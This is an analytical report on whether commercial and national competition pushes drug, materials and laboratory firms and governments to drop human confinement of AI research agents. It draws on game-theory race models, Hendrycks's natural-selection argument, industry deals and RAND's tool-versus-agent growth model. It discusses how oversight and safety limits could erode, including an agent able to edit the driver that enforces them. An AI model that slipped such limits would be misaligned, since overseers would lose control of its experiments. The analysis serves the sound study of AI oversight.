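A better drug can make up for a late launch. L.E.K. Consulting found 22 drugs that sold better than their order of entry would predict, most of them clearly more effective or safer than the first drug. In one type of lung cancer, for example, Alecensa cut the risk of progression or death by nearly half compared with the earlier Xalkori. Money also helps. None of the more than 40 later entrants sold by small companies beat their predicted sales. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* credits strong marketing for the prospects of Pfizer's Toviaz, the fifth drug in its class, which analysts expected to outsell the third and fourth.

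The pressure in the two-firm game is much weaker if the firms share the market. L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* gives a split of 58% to 42% for a class with two drugs. If the winner of the race gets 58 and the loser 42, a lone autonomous firm that wins 70% of the time can expect 53.2, so autonomy is worthwhile only if c is below 3.2 instead of 20. If later bottlenecks cut its chance of winning to 55%, the threshold falls to 0.8.

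A firm may still want an autonomous laboratory because it hopes to find a better drug, rather than to find one sooner. So far, the evidence supports that hope mainly where software can measure success quickly and reliably.

### Secrecy and scale in materials

The drug figures don't apply to materials, where a firm can often keep a recipe secret instead of patenting it. Secrecy doesn't stop a rival from finding the same catalyst a year later and using it, so a firm that loses the race keeps more than it would if the winner held a patent. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a laboratory is still confined, which makes any agreement on restraint harder to check.

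Scale may matter more than either. Askell and colleagues point out that a large early entrant can spread its research costs over more uses, and that customers may find it costly to switch suppliers. For example, an aircraft maker that has spent years testing one alloy is unlikely to replace it to save a few per cent.

The competition may also have no end point. Suppose two battery makers keep improving the same process, and each successful project cuts costs by 1%. The confined firm completes ten projects a year, and the autonomous firm completes 19, based on the speed-up of 1.9 estimated earlier for materials. After three years the autonomous firm's costs are 24% below its rival's, although neither firm has made a major discovery. In practice the easy improvements would run out, and the confined firm might copy some of its rival's. Even so, a firm could fall behind gradually, with no single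 defeat to alert it to the disadvantage its limits create.

Askell and colleagues note that endless races tend to leave one firm dominant, and that a firm far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. The pressure to drop limits should therefore be strongest when no firm is far ahead.

### Races that may not be races

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks that people call too many situations races. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race. Two players have ten units of wealth each, and weapons cost one unit. A player with more weapons takes everything the other has, so arming is always the best choice.

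Grace then supposes that if anyone builds a powerful AI, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Building alone now returns −1 on average, because the equal chances of gaining ten and losing ten cancel out and building subtracts one. Holding back returns 0 if the other player also holds back. If the other player builds, building too returns −6 and holding back returns −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and two players who expect each other to hold back can both do so without sacrificing anything.

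Another version of the two-firm game replaces c with q, the chance that an accident at either firm leads the government to close the whole field, which destroys the prize for both. Autonomy against a confined rival is then worth 70 × (1 − q), which falls below 50 once q passes 29%. Few laboratories could run a risk close to that in a single project and stay open. The risk of shared catastrophe is therefore a weak reason for drug or materials firms to hold back, though it may be a strong one for the developers of very powerful AI.

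*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that make racing worthwhile. Chess champions may play their hardest, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake. This more general point applies better to drug companies. McKinsey reports that they firmly believe every month of lead time matters, but it found no benefit in its own figures from a lead of up to a year. Companies that act on this belief may drop their limits to gain a lead that doesn't benefit them.

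Competition can push firms to abandon confinement even if they are wrong about what a lead is worth, because they act on what they believe. But a mistaken belief may be easier to change than a real incentive. Better evidence on the value of a lead could reduce the pressure without any agreement between rivals.

The people running a firm may also have different incentives from the firm itself. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care about winning far more than the public does. A research director whose bonus depends on filing the first patent may push to make the firm's AI tools autonomous, even if shareholders would do just as well with a drug that arrives second.

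Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have also refrained from cloning humans, though they never explicitly agreed to. These cases show that commercial value doesn't always prevail. But most of them involve products or procedures that outsiders can see, and a private laboratory that handed more decisions to software would attract much less attention.

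### Selection without bad choices

Confinement could also become less common even if no firm decided to abandon it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition selects among AI systems and their users much as nature selects among organisms. Such selection requires only variation between them, traits that persist over time, and differences in how well they spread. If firms that delegate more to AI grow faster, they will come to make up most of the industry.

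Differences in c can start this process. A start-up can't lose more than it owns, so it may set its c at 5, while an established company with a reputation to protect sets its own at 25. In the original two-firm game, the start-up then chooses autonomy and can expect 65. The established company's best choice is still confinement, and it can expect 30. After several such contests, the start-up will probably have more money for research.

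How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose autonomous laboratories make up 10% of an industry's research capacity and grow by 15% a year, while confined ones grow by 5%. The autonomous ones will reach half of the total after about 24 years. If the autonomous ones grow by only 7% a year, it will take about 116 years, which leaves plenty of time for laws and technology to change. In both cases, the shift would happen sooner if other firms copied the autonomous laboratories or investors moved money to the faster-growing firms.

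Selection can also favour caution. If autonomous laboratories grow by 15% a year but a tenth of them go bankrupt each year after accidents, their total capacity grows by only 3.5%, and the confined laboratories' share of capacity slowly rises. This effect depends on who pays for the accidents. If the accidents harm only outsiders and the firms pay nothing, the autonomous laboratories keep growing by 15% a year.

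## What drug, materials and laboratory companies are building and buying

If competition pushes companies to turn AI tools into autonomous agents, firms racing for the same drugs should be spending on systems that run the research cycle. Drug companies have been spending on AI. Pharmvestnik's *Зарубежные фармкомпании заключили 58 сделок в сфере ИИ за два года* cites a Reuters count of 58 large AI deals between the start of 2025 and 21 September 2026, eleven of them involving Eli Lilly. Drug companies have a strong motive, since patent expiries threaten more than $200 billion of branded-drug revenue by the end of the decade, according to Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026).

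The totals are a poor measure of demand for autonomous research, though. In the largest deal on the list, Novartis bought Avidity Biosciences for $12 billion to get its drugs. That is more than all spending on AI drug discovery through 2025, including partnerships, acquisitions and in-house systems, which estimates cited by Jones Day put at just over $8.5 billion. Looking at what each buyer gets is more useful. Some deals deliver molecular designs, others give staff an assistant, and a few put software in charge of experiments.

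### Molecules from someone else's software

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, sells the output of a confined system. In November 2026 it agreed to look for small molecules against a single cancer target for the American company Merck (also known as MSD). Merck chose the target and supplies some of its own data. Isomorphic makes computer predictions and delivers designs, and Merck handles all later development, from animal tests to sales. For Merck, all four limits hold, much as they do for AlphaFold. It is less clear whether they hold inside Isomorphic, because Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions "powerful proprietary agents" that work alongside its design models.

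This narrow role has not deterred investors. According to the figures in pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic adds MSD to partner roster, and other deals* (2026), Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion since March 2025. Medra, a start-up that sells access to an autonomous laboratory, has raised a little over $60 million. Isomorphic's famous parent and plans to develop its own drugs explain part of the difference.

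Lilly has moved from licensing the software of Insilico Medicine, another AI drug-design company, to buying rights to drugs that the software helped produce. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech, inking R&D collab* reports that Lilly licensed the software in 2023 and signed a $100 million partnership with Insilico in November 2025. In March 2026 Lilly bought exclusive rights to certain oral drugs that had not yet reached human trials, and the two companies agreed to work together on further projects that Lilly selects.

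Insilico Medicine (2026) says that between 2021 and 2024 it got 20 compounds ready for formal preclinical development. It reports an average of 12 to 18 months per compound, compared with three to six years by traditional methods, with only 60 to 200 molecules synthesized for each. The company chose both the comparison and the endpoint, and it credits AI and automation together, so the figures don't show how much of the gain depended on software making decisions.

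### Assistants for staff

In June 2026 Sanofi took a five-year licence for K Pro, a system that its maker, Owkin, calls an AI scientist. K Pro combines patient data with agents that support decisions from early discovery to clinical trials. Owkin will also build agents for Sanofi's own research. It describes these as "intelligent assistants, autonomously performing complex tasks", which does not make clear how much they will decide. Owkin does not mention control of laboratory equipment in its announcement.

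Novo Nordisk (2026) announced in April that it would use OpenAI's systems throughout the company, from drug discovery to manufacturing and sales. The agreement includes staff training and a promise of strict human oversight. Pilot projects came first, and full integration is planned for the end of 2026. Competition clearly played a part. Bloomberg's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) reports that Novo was first to market with the current generation of powerful obesity drugs but has since lost share to Lilly. Novo responded by buying general-purpose AI tools for its staff and did not announce an autonomous laboratory.

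Bayer's agreement with Phylo (2026) leaves people with more control. Phylo's agents gather evidence from papers and biological data, and show the sources and methods behind each result so that Bayer's scientists can judge it themselves. Anthropic sells a similar tool, Claude Science, which pharmaphorum's *Anthropic AI tool conducts physical scientific experiments* describes as a workbench with more than 60 built-in functions for fields such as genomics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, the workbench can also connect to a laboratory's internal software and electronic notebooks.

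A company can give an assistant more autonomy more easily than it can a design service, which supplies a list of molecules. The assistant is an agent that already works with the company's data and software, so it has some of the permissions described earlier. Letting it act as well as advise may require only a new connection and a manager's consent.

### Software in charge of experiments

Lilly's agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) is the closest a large drug company has come to paying for an autonomous research cycle. The two companies plan to connect Lilly's "agentic wet labs" to computer models, so that AI-assisted experiments run day and night and each result improves the models. They call this a "scientist-in-the-loop" framework but don't specify in the announcement what the scientist must approve.

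Nvidia and Eli Lilly will jointly invest up to $1 billion over five years in staff, buildings and computing. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) reports that the companies did not elaborate on the financial terms. Even if Lilly paid the whole sum, $200 million a year would be less than 2% of the about $11 billion it spent on research and development in 2024. That would be enough for a serious experiment, but not to change how the company does most of its research.

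Medra promises more autonomy. A scientist gives its software an objective, and the software reviews the literature, designs experiments, coordinates the robots that run them, analyses the results and refines the procedure for the next run. Medra says this requires minimal human intervention and keeps scientists in control of research goals. By that description, the system is at level 3 on King's scale. Customers hand over the choice of the next experiment but not the research question, as one would expect if commercial pressure is strongest on the routine parts of research.

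Medra built its San Francisco laboratory in 77 days and opened it in April 2026. Universities, drug companies and government bodies, including an American defence research agency, are using it in a trial limited to selected customers. Much of the work is developing and running test procedures for antibodies, proteins and gene editing. Michelle Lee, Medra's chief executive, says adjusting such a procedure often takes months, so customers may simply want to hand off a tedious job.

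Lila Sciences, founded by the investment firm Flagship Pioneering, has the same plan on a larger scale. By October 2025 it had raised $550 million for what it calls AI Science Factories, where AI models propose ideas in biology, chemistry and materials science and automated equipment tests them. It planned to open this platform to outside companies.

A firm can also delegate much of its research without owning a robot. Mithril Medicine, which was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, he used Claude to organise contracts, logistics and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and one treatment went from idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. Anthropic bought the company in October 2026. Staff at the outside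 laboratories did the physical work and could have refused an order that looked dangerous. But because the work was split between so many laboratories, probably few of the staff could see the project's overall purpose.

The table compares the main deals, including one between the drug company Incyte and the design company Genesis. The terms of that deal come from BioSpace's *Lilly, BMS, Incyte strike deals to keep biopharma’s AI integration rolling*.

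| Date | Parties | What the buyer gets | Upfront or planned spending | Conditional payments | What the system decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Lilly and NVIDIA | Partly automated research cycle | Up to $1 billion over five years, shared | None announced | Not specified beyond AI-assisted experiments | Not specified beyond "scientist-in-the-loop" |
| March 2026 | Lilly and Insilico | Designed molecules | $115 million | About $2.6 billion, plus royalties | Helps find targets and design molecules | Which projects to pursue, and all trials |
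| April 2026 | Novo Nordisk and OpenAI | Assistant | Undisclosed | None announced | Which patterns and candidates to flag | What to do with them |
| From April 2026 | Medra and closed-beta customers | Control of the research cycle | Undisclosed | None announced | Experimental plans and changes to procedures | Research goals |
| May 2026 | Incyte and Genesis | Designed molecules | $120 million | Up to $232 million per project, plus royalties | Proposes molecules | Targets and development |
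| June 2026 | Sanofi and Owkin | Assistant | Undisclosed | None announced | Steps within research tasks | Tasks and development decisions |
| October 2026 | Bayer and Phylo | Assistant | Undisclosed | None announced | How to gather and analyse evidence | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| November 2026 | Merck and Isomorphic | Designed molecules | Undisclosed fee | Undisclosed, plus royalties | Proposes molecules | Target, testing and development |

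Nearly every company in the table says that its scientists remain in charge, but these promises limit the software to different degrees. Bayer's scientists use agents to prepare evidence, then decide themselves what follows from it. Medra's customers can let software choose hundreds of experiments and still keep their promise. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to reassure the scientists who will use their products.

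### Materials and engineering

Periodic Labs is betting that faster laboratory work will pay off in materials, where discoveries don't have to go through clinical trials. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on the crystal-predicting tool GNoME at Google DeepMind, launched the company in September 2025 with $300 million. They plan to build autonomous laboratories whose experiments will supply data that no published paper contains, and one of their goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. While it built the laboratories, Periodic was selling a more limited assistant. The first customer the founders described, a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips had trouble getting rid of heat, was getting agents that would help its engineers interpret experimental data.

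CuspAI, a British company that raised $100 million in the same month, offers a service closer to Isomorphic's. Customers specify the properties they need, and its software proposes materials that might have them. Investors in materials research are therefore funding both autonomous laboratories and software limited to design.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is already a working example of an autonomous cycle in engineering software. The experiments it runs are programs. An engineer supplies a starting program and a way of scoring it. Language models then propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the basis for the next round, without anyone approving the individual rounds.

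Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. Although the search was autonomous, the scheduling rule was a short piece of code that engineers could read and debug before using it, which was partly why Google preferred it to a neural network.

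This arrangement suits software, where a failed version normally does no harm. A chemistry laboratory can't save all its checking for the end, because an experiment may be dangerous even if nobody uses the result.

### Connecting agents to instruments

Most laboratories have machines from several manufacturers that can't communicate with each other. Connecting them can take specialists weeks or months, which has made autonomous laboratories expensive and so helped keep scientific AI confined to use as a tool. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic developed with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, is meant to cut that work to hours or minutes. By August 2026, a first group of laboratories and manufacturers was testing it.

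Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions for that machine. The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can read this file and start operating a machine it has never used before. The standard works with any company's AI model.

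For long or very fast jobs, the agent can write a program that runs the devices without further reasoning. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked a camera until it learned how its adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. A scientist couldn't usefully approve each movement of such a script, but could read and test it before the first run. An agent that chooses each step as it goes is harder to check in advance.

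The early results are promising but come from Anthropic and its partners. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent built a controller that restores a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But in a test at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles in the samples for software failures, and its first response made more foam, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. Human experts had to step in.

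The standard makes the third premise of the argument from competition more plausible, because a rival copying an autonomous laboratory could skip most of the work of connecting the robots. Anthropic plans to release the standard freely after further safety tests, and equipment makers such as Tecan are already adding support for it. The standard could also make some limits easier to keep, because a maximum temperature or volume enforced by the driver applies whichever agent the laboratory uses, provided the agent can't edit the driver. At present, every laboratory has to build such limits for itself.

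### From a prompt to a drug

The most ambitious plan appears in "From Prompt to Drug", a 2026 article in *ACS Central Science* by researchers at Insilico and Lilly. In its example, a scientist types a request to design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico's summary of the article, a central AI controller would pass the work to specialised agents. Some would look for a biological target, and others would design molecules, have machines make and test them, and revise the designs. Further agents would predict clinical trial results and suggest how to run the trials. People would set the goal and the system would form the subsidiary questions, which puts the plan at about level 4 on King's scale.

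The plan also covers old equipment that can't connect to a computer. Humanoid robots would operate it around the clock, which the researchers call "humanoid-in-the-loop". They say the basic components already exist, but their examples automate separate steps, and nobody has shown the whole system working.

The article also recommends that the system keep auditable records, that people oversee high-stakes decisions, and that clinical trials include "AI arms" to check whether the predictions hold up in patients. These safeguards respond to three dangers the researchers acknowledge: invented facts, biased data and errors that spread from one step to the next.

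Errors can spread quickly in a long chain of decisions. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes this problem in a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule had known side effects on the liver or bile ducts. A small mistake in such a search can affect which tools the agent uses next and which evidence it relies on. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the rest. All ten steps will be right only 60% of the time. If a scientist checks the work after the fifth step and corrects every mistake, the chance rises to 77%, although a real reviewer would miss some mistakes.

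How much control people would keep depends on what counts as a high-stakes decision. Starting a clinical trial is one, but choosing the ninetieth molecule to make probably isn't, although an unusual synthesis could be dangerous. If people approved only the target, the first synthesis of any hazardous compound and the start of trials, they would add little delay to a year-long project. Researchers at Insilico and Lilly recommend keeping people involved, even though both companies would profit from such a system.

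### What AI has delivered so far

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. An Insilico drug was in a late-stage trial in China. The company had earlier tested its treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

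Isomorphic is well funded but has not yet tested a drug in people. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that the first trials would start by the end of 2026, but in November he declined to give a new date. Pharmaphorum expects them to start in 2027.

*Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most were still in early development. About nine in ten conventional drugs fail in clinical trials. If AI-enabled drugs do no better, about 13 of the 129 will succeed, and if AI doubles the success rate, about 26 will. Too few have finished their trials to tell which estimate is closer. Waqas Haque, who helped compile the count, doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often, and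 doubts they will win approval sooner because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks.

Drug companies report larger gains before the trials begin. In the same story, seven of them describe using AI in early research, saving up to half the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic. Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’* reports that AstraZeneca's design software has halved the time it takes to find promising molecular structures. These are the companies' own claims, often made to investors. Business Standard's *Global pharma uses AI to speed drug timelines, but adoption remains uneven* quotes Stefan Miltenyi, the founder of Miltenyi Biotec, who sees only a limited effect on products now reaching the clinic.

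Many of the savings come from outside the laboratory. Pfizer's chief executive called AI the main reason for the company's recent productivity gains, which helped it cut billions from research and administrative costs. But in BioSpace's *AI Is Changing Pharma's Bottom Line Now*, John Wu of the consultancy BCG says that proof that AI can design drugs that humans couldn't "has yet to emerge". PYMNTS reports that Enveda, a drug developer, used Claude to cut the time for reviewing the manufacturing records that a company files before a trial from almost 26 hours to just under three.

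Surveys of AI spending are weak evidence of how often research departments let agents make decisions. PYMNTS's research arm found that 84% of healthcare firms expected to spend more on AI over the following year, but its survey counts a hospital that buys letter-writing software the same as a drug company that automates its chemistry.

### Whether buyers want autonomy or results

The contracts are better evidence of what buyers value. Lilly paid Insilico about 4% of the headline price upfront, and the rest depends on how the drugs fare in development and sales. Isomorphic's earlier deals with Lilly and Novartis brought it just over $80 million upfront and could bring about $3 billion more. Under such terms, buyers pay mostly for molecules that work, regardless of whether a person or a program chose the experiments.

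Drug companies buy conventional research on similar terms, so these terms don't suggest special doubts about AI. In the week of the Merck deal, according to pharmaphorum, Novartis agreed to pay Taiwan's OBI Pharma $30 million upfront and up to $2 billion later for work on antibody drugs, so the first payment was about 1.5% of the total. Most drug candidates fail, and conditional payments leave much of the loss with the seller. They also leave the seller free to automate. A design company has a reason to use autonomous experiments if they help it earn milestone payments sooner, and its customer may never ask whether it uses them.

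Novo Nordisk's results suggest how much a company can gain without giving up control. Novo told Reuters that AI had cut the number of rounds in which it designs, makes and tests molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. That reduces the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Fewer rounds alone would have reduced it to 24 weeks, and a system that only recommends molecules can achieve that. Shorter rounds save the other 12 weeks, perhaps partly through automation, but a chemist could still approve each round. If each approval took two days, the three approvals would add about a week.

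Sanofi's example favours tools even more. The company says it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, because AI helped it turn early biological findings into clinical decisions and skip a dose-finding study. Autonomous laboratories can't shorten clinical trials, but here a computer analysis made one unnecessary. People still had to decide that skipping the study was safe.

So far, most buyers are paying for results that confined systems can also supply. The main exceptions are Lilly's project with NVIDIA and the laboratories of Medra and Lila, where customers are partly paying for work that continues without waiting for staff. Public announcements may understate the demand, since a company that automates its own laboratory does not have to announce it. Some firms plan to go further. Robert Plenge, the research chief of Bristol Myers Squibb, told Reuters that the company's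 next step is to connect its AI models to laboratory automation. Genentech says in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that it is building infrastructure for "autonomous, closed-loop discovery".

AI suppliers may add to the pressure by becoming competitors. The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* reports that Anthropic has six partnerships in drug development and also runs its own projects, while Isomorphic develops cancer drugs alongside its work for others. Charl van Zyl, who heads the Danish drugmaker Lundbeck, doesn't yet regard AI companies as rivals but sees a risk that they will become rivals. Adam Steensberg of Zealand Pharma, another Danish company, expects speed to matter most in the business. A drug company can require its own scientists to approve every experiment, but it can't impose that rule on a supplier that opens a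 laboratory and starts working on the same disease.

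## Why governments fund autonomous research

A drug company that automates its laboratory hopes to win a patent or sell a better drug. A government also gains when a discovery makes other firms more productive or its citizens healthier, and it has to deal with accidents the company doesn't pay for. The government also wants military strength, which depends on how its technology compares with a rival's. It can set the same limits for all domestic firms, but not for firms abroad.

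These differences can make a government either more or less cautious than a firm. In the two-firm patent race described earlier, a firm that switches to autonomy while its rival stays confined raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and the patent is worth 100. Suppose autonomy costs the firm 10 and does 30 of damage to other people in the same country. If both firms are in that country, the government gains nothing when one wins instead of the other, so it should want both to stay confined. If the rival is foreign, the government counts its own firm's expected gain of 20, but the total cost of 40 is still larger. Autonomy becomes worthwhile for the government only if it values winning at more than 200, perhaps because the discovery has military uses. Fear of a foreign rival can therefore lead a government to speed up laboratories it would otherwise restrain.

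### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, estimated how much growth a country would give up by confining AI to the role of a tool. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many of them as their computers allow.

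The difference lies in what counts as labour:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωM))^(1 − α)

Y is the country's output, K its physical capital (such as machines and buildings), A its level of technology and L the number of human workers. M is the number of AI workers, each doing the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35.

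If a country with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents that each do the work of two people, its effective labour doubles. With the same capital and technology, output rises by 57%, because 2^0.65 is about 1.57. Tools can't add to labour in this model, so they raise output only by helping researchers improve technology (A).

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, so 100 researchers with the best tools do the work of 190. In Agent World, AI agents work as additional researchers, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people. If 1,000 agents that are each five times as productive as a person join 100 human researchers, the group does the work of 5,100 people. In both worlds, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a country needs more and more research to keep technology improving at the same rate.

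The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the country buys and how many agents each unit can run. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents may also grow faster than the amount of hardware, as computing gets cheaper. Most of these values are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
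|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size in 2045, where an economy without AI is 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agents raised annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

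The largest gains came in runs where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and growth hardly improved where they made up less than a quarter. Sytsma suggests that countries adopting agents gradually could fall permanently behind. But in the model, a high share of agents mostly results from cheap computing and efficient agents, which would speed up growth anyway. The runs don't show that a country whose agents are expensive would gain much by replacing nearly all its scientists.

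### The price of waiting

Sytsma also estimated the value of a one-year speedup in reaching the point where agents can multiply. The median was about 60% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), with 90% of runs between 20% and 380%. For the United States, he puts the value of each month gained at about $1.4 trillion. A government that believed this would hesitate to delay even a few months for extra safety tests.

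He then calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify choosing it anyway. The lower figure applies to a government that strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few runs with enormous growth. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years' GDP, confinement would have to reduce the chance of one by 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for the most cautious government in the calculation, or by 5.6 points for the least cautious. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the required benefit rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP.

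The model gives an upper bound on the gains from autonomy, as Sytsma intended. It assumes that agents are safe, do what people want and can replace human workers perfectly, and that the economy adapts without unemployment or political resistance. It also ignores electricity shortages at the data centres.

Sytsma's model is pessimistic about tools. It defines Tool World as an economy whose growth is limited by the human population, so the advantage of agents is largely assumed. After twenty years of progress in tools, that economy is only 3% larger than one without AI. Even the best tool in the model less than doubles a researcher's output, whereas the algorithms reviewed earlier typically needed only a sixth as many experiments as simple methods such as random choice. Choosing experiments is only one part of research, but this suggests that some tools could do better than the model allows.

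A government also has options besides these two worlds. It could require human approval of experiments with viruses but still let agents run warehouses, which would give it some of Agent World's extra labour without autonomous research in biology.

The model contains one economy and no rival states. At the median growth rates, a country that allowed agents would be about 13% richer after five years than a country that started equally rich but did not allow them. The slower country might therefore have time to see that agents worked and follow the leader. It would have less time in the runs with explosive growth, or if the leader turned an early advantage into military power. Following would also be harder if the leader restricted sales of computer chips, because Sytsma found that the best predictors of the difference in growth were the number of agents a given amount of computing can support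 and the share of output spent on computing.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme of this kind treats AI research as a contest between nations. President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025) describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It directs the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's national laboratories, to build a platform that combines supercomputers, government data and AI models.

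The order calls for tools such as predictive models and design software, as well as AI agents "to test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs". It gave the department 240 days to review robotic laboratories and factories capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the planned system a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" that will power robotic laboratories. That would put it at level 3 on King's scale.

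Trump's order includes rules on cybersecurity, classified data and the vetting of users, but none on when a person must approve an experiment. The energy secretary's yearly report to the president has to cover scientific advances, partnerships and the platform's capabilities, but not accidents. National laboratories have their own safety rules, so their robots won't necessarily run unsupervised, but the programme's leaders have to show the president faster science without having to show that people are still in control.

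Darío Gil, the director and the department's under secretary for science, told FedScoop in an interview for *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that teams were using powerful AI to attack the platform and test its defences. Such tests may stop outsiders from breaking in, but they don't show whether the platform's own agents can choose safe experiments.

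### What the money buys

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the Department of Energy's first $320 million for the mission, in December 2025, was mostly for national laboratories. In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million to teams that would apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, from nuclear energy to biotechnology. On 8 October it awarded $159 million to 12 of the larger projects and put the total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Gil said in November that researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*), so fewer than 6% succeeded.

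Most of the 12 awards made in October seem to pay for tools. Judging by the department's short descriptions, at least seven support simulations, databases or design methods. For example, one team will build a computer model of a fusion device, and another will expand a database of RNA structures so that AI can learn from it. A project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory goes further, developing a shared system to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously.

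Some projects could become either tools or autonomous agents. MAESTRO, led by the University of California, Irvine, will use several AI agents to map, stimulate and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. If the agents recommend where to inject water and engineers decide, MAESTRO will be a tool. If the agents control the pumps, it will be an autonomous agent, and a mistake could cause harm outside the project, since injecting fluid underground can trigger earthquakes. The department doesn't specify in its description which MAESTRO will be.

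The American military's research agency, DARPA, also has a contract with Medra, a start-up that runs an autonomous laboratory, for much the same service Medra sells to drug companies. The military can therefore use an autonomous laboratory without building one, and its money helps a commercial supplier.

Gil has described the Genesis Mission's AI both as a tool for scientists and as a system that would work autonomously. In February he told FedScoop that AI was the newest instrument for scientists and that the science came first. Later that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he said "agentic workflows" would handle a complex chain of scientific tasks, and predicted that research would become a hundred times faster. Under Amdahl's law, automation could speed up research a hundredfold only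 if it removed at least 99% of the time it takes. That might happen in simulations, but not in a project that has to wait for a clinical trial or a new factory.

### Speed, China and Congress

Gil often cites China as a reason to hurry. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes him asking at a Washington event in April how fast "strategic competitors and adversaries", namely China, were moving. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said. He also warned of strategic surprises from which a country could not recover. A government that fears such surprises would value winning far more than any firm does.

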